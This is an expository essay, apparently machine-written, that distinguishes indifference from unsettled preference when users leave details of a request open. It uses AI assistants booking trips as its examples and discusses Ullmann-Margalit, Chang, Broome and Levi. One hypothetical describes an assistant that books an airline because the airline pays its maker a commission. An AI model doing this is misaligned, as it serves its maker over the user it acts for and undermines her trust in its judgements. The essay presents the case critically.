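# Indifference and unsettled preference in requests that leave details open

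## What a missing detail in a request can mean

A request describes a result that one party wants another to bring about, but never completely. A customer who orders a taxi to the station, for example, doesn't specify the route or the colour of the car. Whoever carries out the request has to fill in the rest, whether that is a travel agent, a secretary or an AI assistant (a program built on a language model that can search, write and make bookings for its user). Here, a *detail* is any feature of the result that the request does not fix, and an *option* is one way of filling it in.

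Users leave some details open because they do not care about them, and others because they would care but have not worked out what they want. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the 1950s about how to tell a person who does not care from one who has not made up her mind. The problem has become practical now that people delegate tasks to software.

### One request, three open details

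A user asks her assistant to book a weekend away in May for two, under 900 euros. The assistant has to choose a city, a flight and a room.

The hotel has two available rooms on the same floor, with the same size, price and view. The user ranks them as equally good, which is called *indifference*, so either satisfies the request. The assistant can take one without a reason to prefer it to the other, which is known as *picking*.

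A user asks for a flight, and the cheapest one leaves at 6 a.m. She would never book a flight before 7, but she did not mention this because it did not occur to her that anyone would. Her preference is *settled but unsaid*, meaning that she already has it and would state it at once if asked.

The request also leaves the city open. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems can recognise difficult choices, compares Lisbon, which is cheaper, with Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Both trips fit the user's budget. She loves the architecture and also likes saving money, and she has not come to prefer either city. This is an *unsettled preference*. Hers is unsettled because her reasons favour different cities, but a preference can also be unsettled because the person has not formed one yet or has never thought about the matter. If the assistant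 asks which city she wants, she will have to work out an answer because she has no existing preference to report.

Her message doesn't mention rooms, departure times or cities, so an assistant that has only the message can't tell the three omissions apart. A good assistant will also use other knowledge, for instance that few people care which of two identical rooms they sleep in. But any conclusion it then draws comes entirely from that knowledge, not from her silence.

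Companies that build assistants expect them to fill such blanks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes booking a trip among the tasks that involve "filling in missing details". In its example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a plan in which it says it will assume non-stop flights. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, calls preferences of this sort "background desiderata", meaning implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals. For example, a programmer who wants help with her code probably wants the assistant to stay in the language she is using. Both examples resemble the 7 a.m. rule, and differ from the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, in that the user already has a preference, which the assistant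 has to guess or find out.

### Preferring, ranking as equal, and neither

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, has exact terms for how a person ranks two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines them using one relation, A ≽ B, which means that the person ranks A at least as high as B. If the relation holds in only one direction, the person prefers one option. If it holds in both, they are indifferent, and if it holds in neither, their preference is unsettled.

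| Relation | A ≽ B | B ≽ A | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefers A to B | yes | no | a 9 a.m. flight (A) and a 6 a.m. flight (B) |
| is indifferent between A and B | yes | yes | the two identical rooms |
| has no preference between A and B | no | no | Lisbon and Barcelona |

In the last row, "I have no preference" means that the person has not ranked the two options at all, not even as equal, although in everyday speech it usually means indifference. Preferences with such a gap are called *incomplete*.

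The table rightly has no row for "settled but unsaid", because a preference that the user keeps to herself still belongs in the first row. The only difference is that the assistant doesn't know about it. In the city example, the assistant could know everything about the user's mind and still not find a ranking.

These two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a paper about the platform that assigned French school-leavers to university courses, describes indifference as information and incomparability (its word for two options that stand in no ranking) as a lack of information. This is right in that an applicant who declares two courses equal has committed herself to a judgment, unlike one who leaves the pair blank. But a blank can come from an applicant who has a ranking and did not write it down, or from one who has no ranking. "Lack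 of information" covers both cases, which are the same two as in the examples of the flight and the city.

### Completeness and transitivity

Economists commonly assume that a person's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, such as two hotels, cities or careers, the person either prefers one or considers them exactly as good as each other.

Everyday preferences are not complete rankings and mostly do not need to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person choosing one of five things who knows which she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

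One old defence of assuming completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports but does not share, is that "people, in the end, make choices". The user will end up in Lisbon, in Barcelona or at home, and she will have chosen whichever it is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness follows, because she always makes some choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts this reading, popular among economists, with the one most philosophers and decision theorists hold, on which a preference is a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another. Such judgements explain choices but are not themselves choices, so a person can choose without having made one.

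On the first reading, the unsettled category is empty. The user either is indifferent or prefers one of the cities, and her booking will show which cities she was willing to choose. Only the second reading allows a distinction between not caring and not having decided. Even then, indifference is hard to tell from incomplete preference, a difficulty that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, discussed as early as 1954.

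The other standard assumption is *transitivity*. If the user ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. So if the two rooms are equally good to her, and a room with a balcony is better than one of them, the balcony room must also be better than the other.

The usual argument for transitivity is that a person whose preferences aren't transitive can lose money for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. She walks into a shop with A, and the dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has the stamp she came with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again.

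People do violate transitivity, though, and not always foolishly. A drinker might be offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she may rank each as equal to the next yet clearly prefer the first to the thousandth. The same would happen to the traveller if a fare rose one cent at a time. Transitivity is best treated as a reasonable idealisation for choices among a few clearly different options, such as two cities.

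A *completion* fills the gaps in a user's preferences. It is one full ranking of the options that keeps every preference and tie she already has. Suppose she is deciding among four trips, Lisbon or Barcelona with a flight at 9 a.m. or at 6 a.m., and her only preference is for the later flight over the earlier one to the same city. Allowing ties, thirteen transitive rankings of the four trips respect this preference. Lisbon at 9 is alone at the top in five, Barcelona at 9 is alone at the top in another five, and the two share first place in three. No completion has a 6 a.m. flight at the top, and the identical rooms are tied in all of them. The assistant can therefore book a later flight and either room whichever completion the user ends up with, but it cannot choose the city on that basis.

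A user with a gap in her preferences need not be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Jeffrey with the requirement that most decision theorists now favour, which is weaker than having to rank every pair of options. Under it, a person's preferences must be *coherently extendible*: she may leave pairs unranked, as long as she could rank them without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

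A person who leaves a detail out of a request may have a settled preference that she hasn't noticed. She may think she has no view on early flights, for example, then realize after a moment's thought that she had one all along. In other cases, such as the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, the preference could be settled in several ways, and nothing about the person yet determines which. There may also be preferences that nobody can settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

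### Two opposite errors

Suppose the assistant treats the choice of city like the choice of room. It sees that both trips fit the request and books Lisbon because it is cheaper. It has then made a decision that belonged to the user. Anthropic says Claude must respect the user's right to decide about matters "within their own life and purview", and where to spend a free weekend is surely one of those. The user may enjoy Lisbon, but she may never learn that Barcelona was affordable, and so never consider how much the architecture was worth to her.

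Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between the two cities for a weekend, though tossing a coin seems wrong in the much graver case of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French against the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. That seems right about a traveller who picks for herself, because she knows that she is torn and can ignore the coin if it lands on Lisbon and she is disappointed. An assistant that books Lisbon because it takes her to be indifferent gives her no such chance. The harm is small if she can cancel for free, and it grows with the price of the trip and the difficulty of undoing it.

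The opposite error is to treat the choice of room as if it mattered as much as the choice of city. The assistant asks whether she would like room 214 or room 215, and she has to read the question, work out that either room is fine, and answer. A weekend away involves dozens of such details, and answering questions about all of them would be more trouble than booking the trip herself. OpenAI warns that trivial questions may waste the user's time and attention, and that people who have to confirm every small step may get into the habit of confirming everything. A user who has approved six choices of rooms and seat rows without much thought may approve the seventh the same way, even if it is the choice of city.

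OpenAI's remedies are to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to state an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a trivial question. Both work well for the 6 a.m. flight but less well for the city, because the traveller hasn't decided where to go. What most travellers like is weak evidence of what she will choose. If the assistant says it will assume Lisbon, she at least learns that there was a choice, but Lisbon also gains an advantage over the other cities before she has decided.

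The *Model Spec* describes two quite different requests as ambiguous. In one, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester without mentioning the state. In the other, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. The first user almost certainly has one Rochester in mind, but the second may not yet know whether she wants the card to be funny or romantic. OpenAI sensibly recommends guessing in the first case and asking in the second. But its rule is to weigh the drawbacks of a wrong assumption against those of asking, and the second user may not yet have a preference for the assistant to get wrong.

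### What has to be found out

The request looks the same in all of these states, and watching what the user does is not enough for an assistant, or anyone else, to tell them apart, because each state can lead to the same booking. Wang notes that at least three histories can lie behind a choice of Lisbon: the traveller preferred it from the start, she had no preference and picked it arbitrarily, or she was torn at first and came to prefer it by thinking it over. Picking Lisbon out of indifference would be a fourth.

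A user has *determinate intent* when there is a fact about which results would satisfy what she wants. Work on AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as clicking and buying, often assumes that there is such a fact. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts a query as underspecified when the query and its context do not uniquely determine the sequence of actions that the user intended, which assumes that she intended one. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or more likely has a specific intent that she failed to communicate. The two rooms fit the first description and the 7 a.m. rule fits the second. A user torn between two cities fits neither, because she would not be content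 with just any city and has no specific one in mind.

Determinate intent may matter even for details the user is indifferent about, such as the rooms. There is no fact about which room she wants, but the assistant can take either only because either would satisfy her, and that is a fact about what she wants. With the city, the assistant seems to need a fact about which city she wants, and there is no such fact.

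## Indifference: when any choice will do

A traveller offered two identical hotel rooms, like a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans, can only pick, because no difference in preference determines which one to take. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), a philosophical article by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, analyses such cases, using supermarket shelves as its standard example. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes their definition of choosing: people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take.

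To be in a picking situation, a shopper must rank two cans of soup as equally good, be able to take only one, and prefer either can to none. The last condition excludes someone who dislikes soup. She may also rank the cans as equal, but she doesn't need to pick one because she can leave without either.

Options don't have to be identical for a person to be indifferent between them. Champagne (2015), in *Don’t Be an Ass*, a paper on the limits of rational choice, argues that a person can be as stuck between a soup can and a banana as between two soup cans, and that the difference is unimportant "provided one desires each equally". The proviso matters because people with incomplete preferences also get stuck, though they don't desire each option equally. In the hard cases that *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) describes, there are reasons for each option and it seems wrong to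 pick one arbitrarily, which it doesn't with soup cans.

### Why picking is rational

In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Champagne notes that the medieval philosopher al-Ghazali earlier told a similar story about a man and two equally tempting dates, and concluded that people must have a capacity to differentiate between two similar things. Leibniz thought that the situation could never arise, because some reason, perhaps too slight to notice, always inclines the will toward one option.

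The story is less puzzling if one counts starving as a third option. The donkey has an excellent reason to eat one of the bales, and eating either one serves that reason as well as anything could. Only standing still is worse than another option, so only standing still is irrational.

Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A person who chooses can say what is better about the option she took, while a person who picks can only defend her decision to stop comparing. In Champagne's example, an experimenter could tell a customer the weight of each soup can to any number of decimal places, and she would start picking once the weights matched or she stopped caring, whichever came first. Champagne points out that anyone who insists she keep comparing has no standard for when to stop. Comparing also takes time, and for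 two cans of soup that time is soon worth more than anything she could gain.

Stone describes picking without a reason as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Such processes can have patterns, so the picks need not be random. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*, reports that shoppers reaching for a bottle favour the middle of the display, while the first position on a ballot has the advantage. Someone who watched a shopper take the middle bottle every week might wrongly conclude that she prefers it. Champagne notes that firms pay a lot to put their products in conspicuous spots. They presumably do so because position decides many picks.

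### Fish, milk and rugs

A user can rank several options as equal and still not be satisfied by any of them, because they may be equally bad. A traveller who refuses to fly before 7 a.m. may rank the 5.50 and the 6.00 flights as equal, but she wants neither.

What a person says she wants is an unreliable guide to which options would satisfy her. In *Specifying Desires*, the philosopher Delia Fara (2012) gives the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. A poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. A report of what someone wants can be true even though it leaves out part of what she wants, which Fara calls the *problem of underspecification*.

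The example is a problem for the widely held *standard view*, which holds that whatever makes a desire's stated content true satisfies the desire. Any fish would then satisfy Fiona's desire. Defenders of the standard view can reject the intuition about the minnow, so Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, look for evidence in what people are disposed to do.

Grant and Phillips-Brown's main character, Millie, is eating a chocolate chip cookie. She says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing stops her from drinking it, but she doesn't. Grant and Phillips-Brown start from the principle that people are disposed to satisfy their desires. More exactly, if a desire would be satisfied in all and only the situations with some feature, the person is disposed to do what she believes will bring that feature about. So if Millie's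 desire would be satisfied in all and only the situations in which she drinks milk, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, which she knows is milk. She isn't, so her desire must be for something narrower, such as fresh milk. Yet her statement that she wants to drink some milk is true.

Grant and Phillips-Brown compare Millie with Portia, who wants a Porsche and feels drawn to it but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. Millie sees nothing attractive in sour, clumpy milk, so there is no attraction for another desire to overcome. This is a reply to the objection that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but that another desire, such as not wanting to be ill, stops her.

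They also give the case of Trina, who wants a tree in her garden by tonight to hide her neighbour's plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees available today are bonsais. If a friend offered to plant one at no trouble to her, she wouldn't care either way. No competing desire keeps her from planting a bonsai, but she still isn't disposed to plant one.

Trina is indifferent to the bonsai because she ranks having one and not having one equally, but the bonsai doesn't satisfy her. A gardener would be free to pick it only if Trina ranked it equally with a tree tall enough to hide the statue. "I don't care whether you plant it" and "I don't care which tree you plant" both express indifference, but a gardener learns nothing from the first about which trees would do.

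Another philosopher, David Braun, defends the standard view in two ways, and Farokhi Kakesh (2023) rejects both in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*. Braun's first defence is that a speaker can say something false while getting something true across. For example, a teacher who says she wants everyone to arrive on time means her students, although her words arguably cover all of humanity. Applied to Millie, this would mean that she doesn't really want milk and says she does only to convey that she wants fresh milk.

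Grant and Phillips-Brown answer by considering who would have to take back what they said if challenged. The teacher would have to admit that she doesn't want *everyone* to come. A woman who says at a party in London that she lives in Paris, when she lives just outside it, would have to admit that she doesn't live in Paris itself. Millie would have nothing to take back if someone pointed out that she wants fresh milk, because it would still be true that she wants milk. This seems right, and it suggests that what she said was true but incomplete.

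Braun's second defence is that the person has two desires. Farokhi Kakesh illustrates it with Jamie, who wants a Persian rug for his living room and is given a Persian wall hanging. On Braun's account, the gift satisfies Jamie's desire for a Persian rug but not his desire for a living-room rug, and Jamie himself remains unsatisfied. Farokhi Kakesh replies that Jamie's feelings don't determine whether his desire is satisfied. A fan's desire for a football team to win is satisfied when it wins, even if the fan never hears the result, and a blindfolded man who enjoys a perfect imitation of chocolate cake has not had the cake he wanted.

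Farokhi Kakesh nevertheless defends the standard view by distinguishing two readings of "Jamie wants a Persian rug". On the *de dicto* reading, he wants anything that fits the description. On the *de re* reading, he has a particular rug, or type of rug, in mind. The wall hanging would satisfy Jamie's desire only on the de dicto reading, and the context shows that this reading is wrong. So the standard view doesn't imply that the wall hanging satisfies him. Farokhi Kakesh treats Millie's case the same way, denying that she believes spoiled milk would satisfy her desire. But Grant and Phillips-Brown's argument relies instead on her believing that drinking spoiled milk is drinking milk, which she surely does.

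This defence also makes the standard view much less useful to anyone carrying out a request. If the content of a desire depends on what the speaker has in mind, nobody can tell from the words alone which results would satisfy it. Jamie's mother bought the wrong rug whether the missing condition belongs in the content of his desire, in a second desire or in what he meant by "Persian rug".

### Indifference within a range

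Millie isn't fussy about milk, and may be indifferent among all the fresh cartons in a shop. The *range* of her indifference is the set of options that she ranks equally and that would each satisfy her. The word "milk" also covers many things outside that range.

Users seldom state the range and could hardly do so in full. Farokhi Kakesh imagines someone asking Jamie whether he would like a stolen rug, or one that gives his family a fatal skin disease. The questions could go on indefinitely, and Jamie would keep ruling out rugs he had never thought of mentioning. Most of these exclusions are settled but unsaid, like the traveller's rule about flights before 7.

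An assistant can't reliably infer the range from what the user accepts. Suppose Jamie's partner brings home a Persian rug with a different pattern from the one Jamie had in mind, and Jamie is happy with it. Farokhi Kakesh prefers the explanation that Jamie compromised, so the rug satisfies a new desire but not his original one. But Jamie may instead have been wrong about what he wanted, and any Persian rug would have satisfied him from the start. He keeps the rug in both cases, but he was indifferent to the pattern only in the second.

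A result can satisfy the desire behind a request and still be unacceptable. Grant and Phillips-Brown observe that Millie would satisfy her desire for fresh milk by drinking some, even if she also poisoned her mother. So an assistant has to consider the user's other desires, including some unrelated to the request.

### A pair of socks

A user asks for a pair of plain socks and doesn't care about the colour. The shop sells single socks in black and navy, and the assistant picks a black one for the left foot and a navy one for the right. Neither pick looks like a mistake on its own. But the user ranks the four possible pairs as follows, where ~ means "equally good" and ≻ means "better than":

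black and black ~ navy and navy ≻ black and navy ~ navy and black

She has *joint indifference* between the two matching pairs because she ranks them equally as wholes. She lacks *conditional indifference* about the right sock because, if the left sock is black, she wants the right one to be black too. If the assistant picks each sock's colour at random, it will buy a mismatched pair half the time, or four times in five if five colours are on sale.

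An assistant can safely choose a detail in isolation only if the user is indifferent to it however the other details turn out. Suppose a user is choosing between black and navy socks and dislikes mismatched pairs. If she were indifferent to the color of each sock whatever the color of the other, changing one sock at a time would never make a pair better or worse. All four possible pairs would then be equally good, including the mismatched ones. Since she dislikes those, she can't be indifferent to each sock in this sense.

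The remedy is to pick one colour and buy both socks in that colour. The same mistake is harder to notice in a larger task. A traveller may not mind which of a city's two airports she lands at or which one she collects her hire car from, but still want them to be the same airport.

### An airline that pays commission

Another user needs a flight to Vienna. Two airlines fly there at the same time, for the same price and with equally comfortable seats, and she is indifferent between them. Her assistant books one because that airline pays the assistant's maker a commission. She would have been happy with the same ticket if a coin toss had decided it, but she objects when she learns about the commission.

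By Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definitions, the assistant didn't pick, because a difference between the airlines determined the booking. That difference mattered to the assistant's maker but not to the user. She didn't mind which airline the assistant booked, but she did care how it made the selection.

The ticket seems to satisfy the user's desire for a flight. She would readily have booked it herself, so it passes Grant and Phillips-Brown's test. Braun's idea of two desires is unconvincing about Millie but works better here. The user has the flight she wanted, but she also wanted an assistant that acts only on her behalf, and she doesn't have that.

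She has a practical reason to object, too. The assistant had to judge whether the two flights were equally good, and the commission gives the assistant's maker an interest in that judgement. Next time, the second airline might cost 15 euros more or leave a tighter connection, and the assistant might still treat the flights as equal. She would find this hard to check. If she can see that the flights are the same, she may not mind the commission, just as shoppers put up with paid placement on supermarket shelves. But the assistant can't assume she doesn't mind it just because she is indifferent between the airlines.

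### A fact that breaks the tie

Suppose the traveller with the two identical hotel rooms learns that room 215 is above the kitchen, where work starts at five in the morning. She now prefers room 214. Was she really indifferent before?

She was indifferent between the rooms as she knew them. Danan, in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, describes an indifferent person as one who sees the choice as immaterial to her well-being *ex ante*, that is, before she knows how it will turn out. Even if the traveller had known that one room was noisy, she would still have ranked them as equal as long as she thought each was equally likely to be the noisy one. She had preferred quiet all along, and she learned which room suited that preference when she heard about the kitchen.

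Some theorists count only the preferences a person would have with better information. Champagne objects that people always decide on partial information, and that if you tell a shopper halfway through choosing that one can is slightly lighter, you change the decision you set out to describe. That is a good objection if the aim is to describe the shopper, but an assistant acts for the user and may know things she doesn't. If it knows about the kitchen and books room 215, her indifference is no excuse, since she would have stopped being indifferent as soon as it told her. If neither of them could have known, the choice was reasonable and she was unlucky.

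Often the assistant doesn't know the fact but could look it up. The decision to do so should depend on how likely the fact is to break the tie and how much the user would care. For example, it's worth reading a few reviews for complaints about noise, but not weighing soup cans.

### Delegation, lack of thought and weak preferences

A user who tells the assistant "you decide" has delegated the decision, but she may not be indifferent. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999), an essay on how people reduce the burden of deciding, lists delegating and picking as separate strategies. An indifferent person can use either, since, as Danan notes, she might as well take one of the options, randomise or leave the choice to someone else.

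But people also delegate decisions that matter a great deal to them. A patient may let her surgeon choose between two operations because the surgeon knows more. According to *Second-Order Decisions*, delegation makes sense when a suitable delegate has enough time and expertise. Picking requires no expertise, so an indifferent user could leave the choice to a coin toss, but the patient would not want her surgeon to decide that way. If the traveller who is torn between Lisbon and Barcelona asks her assistant to decide, it may choose the city, but her request doesn't show that she finds the two equally good. If she delegated because she trusts its judgement, it should weigh the savings against the architecture as she would.

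Someone who has never thought about a detail isn't indifferent to it either, because she hasn't judged the options equally good. *The Concept of a Genuine Preference* distinguishes between saying that one prefers neither option and saying that either is fine. A traveller who has never wondered whether her hotel has a lift can truthfully say that she prefers neither kind of hotel. She can't yet say that either is fine, and she may want a lift once she remembers her heavy suitcase.

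A preference can also be too weak to be worth stating. Suppose an aisle seat is worth about 50 cents more to a passenger than a window seat. The time spent discussing it would be worth more to her than that, so it makes sense for her not to mention it and for the assistant not to ask. But she isn't indifferent, so if the assistant already knows her preference and both seats cost the same, it should book the aisle. Weak preferences can also add up. If a trip involves forty details like this one, each with two options, and the assistant chooses at random, it will get about twenty wrong and the trip will be worth about 10 euros less to her than it could have been, whereas a passenger who was indifferent between all combinations of those options would lose nothing.

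## Unsettled preferences: torn, not yet formed, never considered

A traveller who has never wondered whether her hotel has a lift has no preference about lifts, and one who is torn between Lisbon and Barcelona has no preference between the cities. Both have an unsettled preference rather than being indifferent. A user's preference is unsettled when her ranking has a gap, so that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds for at least two options that might yet come out on top, and she would care how the gap is filled. She would care because, if she gave the options some thought, she would not simply find them equally good.

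Gaps in a user's preferences don't matter if they are among options she has already ruled out. Some details that a user has never considered don't matter either. A hotel guest who has never thought about the colour of the towels has no ranking of the colours, but if someone asked, he would shrug and be indifferent from then on. Until someone asks, though, neither he nor an assistant can be sure that he wouldn't care.

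Preferences can be unsettled in three ways. The traveller choosing a city is *torn*. She knows both options well, but her reasons favour different cities, so she has a preference conflict. Another user, who wants help with a toast for her sister's wedding, has an *unformed* preference. She would like the toast to be warm and to last under four minutes, but she hasn't yet imagined any specific toasts to choose between. The traveller who has never wondered about lifts doesn't have even a general preference about them, because the detail has *never occurred* to her.

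In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, a paper on life-changing decisions, Baumann (2018) gives a more serious example of a person who has hardly considered the matter. Simone has to decide whether to have a child, and Baumann suggests imagining that she is young and has no view about children. He notes that she has no answer yet, so she isn't indifferent.

A user can move from one of these states to another. After the assistant drafts a funny toast and a sentimental one, the bride's sister may be torn between them.

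### Not knowing the facts

Suppose a traveller wants the cheaper of two hotels but doesn't know which one that is. If asked which she prefers, she will say she can't tell yet. Her preference is still settled, because she lacks only the prices. The assistant can look up the prices and book the cheaper hotel without consulting her.

Facts are less helpful to someone who is torn. The standard example is Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French in England and staying in France with his mother, who had already lost one son. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in the philosophy essay collection *Value Incommensurability*, point out that the student's problem is not a lack of knowledge. He could study the options further and ask friends or experts, and still not learn whether his duty to his country outweighs his duty to his mother.

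Missing facts can also hide a conflict. Suppose the traveller doesn't yet know how much more Barcelona would cost than Lisbon. She would go to Barcelona if the difference were under 40 euros and to Lisbon if it were over 200, but anywhere in between she would be torn. When she says "it depends on the price", she may believe that she only needs to know the difference. She is right if it turns out to be 20 euros, but if it is 120 euros, she still can't decide.

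### Five accounts of being torn

Philosophers have given at least five accounts of what is true of the traveller when the difference is 120 euros. Most of them concern which option is *better*, but a person can prefer an option that isn't better. The accounts therefore apply most directly to a traveller who prefers whichever trip she judges better for her.

Joseph Raz holds that the options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. His best argument concerns goods that people refuse to exchange. As Andersson and Herlitz report it, being married partly involves believing that no sum of money can replace time with one's spouse, so anyone in such a relationship has to treat the two as incomparable. The student's bond with his mother may be like this. The argument works less well for the traveller, who readily trades architecture for money when the difference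 is 20 euros or 300.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, objects that incomparability would mean reason cannot guide such decisions. If there is no truth about how two careers compare, a person can only choose one arbitrarily, yet people often conclude that they had most reason to choose as they did. Raz answers that wanting an option can make it rational to choose it, even though the want was not among the reasons compared. Chang replies that if the want was relevant from the start, Raz has counted it twice, and if it wasn't, he is answering a different question.

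She proposes that the options are *on a par*, which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Two options are on a par when they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but good in very different ways. Lemon sorbet is much tastier than mud, so the difference between them is large and favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. Sorbet and apple pie differ a great deal, since one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but this difference favours neither.

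Chang's argument that such options can still be compared proceeds by small steps. If Barcelona cost 800 euros more, Lisbon would clearly be the better trip. Now reduce the difference one euro at a time. It is hard to believe that a single euro could make two trips impossible to compare when they were comparable a moment earlier. So some comparison must hold even at 120 euros, where the trips seem neither better, worse nor equal. (Andersson and Herlitz illustrate the argument with a poet and a series of ever worse novelists.)

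In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) raise a problem for both Raz and Chang. Almost everyone would infer from "Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan" that Parmesan is better, but the inference fails if the two cheeses are incomparable or on a par. Chang thinks people mistakenly expect values to behave like lengths and weights, which can only be more, less or equal. That may explain some of the inference's appeal, but it doesn't explain why people reason the same way about which subject is more difficult or which philosopher is more influential, though nobody has a scale for measuring either.

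In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, John Broome explains the middle of the range by the vagueness of "better", which he compares with "redder". Some colours are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some definitely aren't, and others are borderline. Similarly, at 120 euros it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Barcelona is the better trip. *Sharpenings* are the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. One sharpening might put the cut-off at 90 euros and another at 150, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

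This account has the advantage of allowing for degrees. The traveller is torn at both 60 and 180 euros, but the case for Barcelona is stronger at 60. Vagueness explains this difference, because every sharpening that favours Barcelona at 180 also favours it at 60, and some favour it only at 60. The difference would be harder to explain if it were definitely true throughout the range that neither trip was better.

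Broome also draws an argument from Sartre's student. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe passage to England today to stay with his mother. Tomorrow only a more dangerous passage is available, and he takes it. He was torn on both days, so each choice looks acceptable, yet he ends up with a worse version of the option he turned down. On every sharpening, either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage. So he definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which day he made it.

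Chang rejects that conclusion. According to an abstract in her *Selected Publications*, part of the point of hard cases may be that they allow people to change direction even if they lose something by it. She also objects that people can resolve vagueness by decree, but not hard cases. They can agree to call a borderline bald man bald, but if the student declares that staying is better, the question of what he should do remains as open as before.

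Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, answers with a science-fiction example. A machine will scramble Alpha's mind and body so thoroughly that there is no fact about whether Omega, the person who emerges, is still Alpha. Beforehand, someone offers Alpha a holiday on condition that Omega does hard labour later. If Alpha is Omega, she will do the labour herself; otherwise, she is making someone else do it. Alpha can't settle the question by declaring that she is Omega, and she would have good reason to feel anguish about the deal. Chang replies to this defence that a question can also stay open where anguish would be absurd, as when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings. She is right that anguish isn't what keeps such questions open, but Williams's example still suggests that a decree can't settle everything that is indeterminate.

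Dorr and colleagues deny that the traveller's ranking has a gap. On their view, she prefers Lisbon, prefers Barcelona or is indifferent, but she doesn't know which. This is a form of *epistemicism*, the view that apparent gaps in the facts are only gaps in someone's knowledge. They argue from ordinary language that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, which is how the preference is naturally expressed in Finnish. If "like more" follows the same logic as "better" in the example of the cheeses, then a person who has any preferences about two things must like one of them more or like them equally. Everyone's preferences would then be complete. Dorr and colleagues think this sounds absurd only because people assume that they always know their own preferences, and so conclude that they have no preference when they can't detect one.

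If they are right, a torn user has a settled preference that she can't report. People can be wrong about what they want, but Chang points out that a person has authority on some questions. Someone who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches may judge that neither would hurt less overall and that they wouldn't hurt equally, and it is hard to see what fact about her own pain she has missed. The view also implies an exact price difference at which the traveller stops preferring Barcelona. Dorr and colleagues accept that almost all words are vague. If "prefers" is vague too, that point may have no definite location, and their position is then closer to Broome's than it first appears.

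In a book also called *Hard Choices*, Isaac Levi rejects the assumption that an agent always has a single ranking of her values. He argues that people often have to choose before they have balanced the things they care about, and that a rational choice then only needs to be *admissible*. Roughly, an option is admissible if it comes first in at least one ranking that the person has not ruled out.

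A simple model shows what this requires. Give each city one score for savings and another for architecture, and let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of savings:

overall value = *w* × savings + (1 − *w*) × architecture

Suppose Lisbon scores 10 for savings and 0 for architecture, Barcelona scores 0 and 10, and Valencia scores 4 and 4. The traveller has ruled out values of *w*, the weight on savings, below 0.3 and above 0.7, but is undecided among the rest. Lisbon comes first if *w* is above 0.5 and Barcelona if it is below. Valencia's value is always 4, while one of the other two always reaches at least 5. For any two of the three cities, which is better depends on which of the remaining weights she uses, so she has no settled preference between them. Yet only Lisbon and Barcelona are admissible. An assistant that booked Valencia as a compromise would choose a city she would not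 put first on any weighting she takes seriously.

Williams uses the same kind of formula but thinks that one of the weights is correct and that it is indeterminate which, whereas on Levi's account the traveller has not adopted a single weight. Levi's account is attractive because it fits what being torn is like and doesn't require a new relation between options. Its main weakness is its limited treatment of sequences of choices. Staying with his mother was admissible for the student on the first day and the dangerous passage was admissible on the second, so something else has to explain what went wrong, if anything did.

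The accounts disagree about whether "I have no preference" can be a definite truth about the traveller:

| Account | The traveller at 120 euros | Is it a definite fact that she has no preference and isn't indifferent? |
|---|---|---|
| incomparability (Raz) | no comparison holds between the trips | yes |
| parity (Chang) | the trips are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal | yes |
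| vagueness (Broome, Williams) | it is borderline whether Barcelona is better | no |
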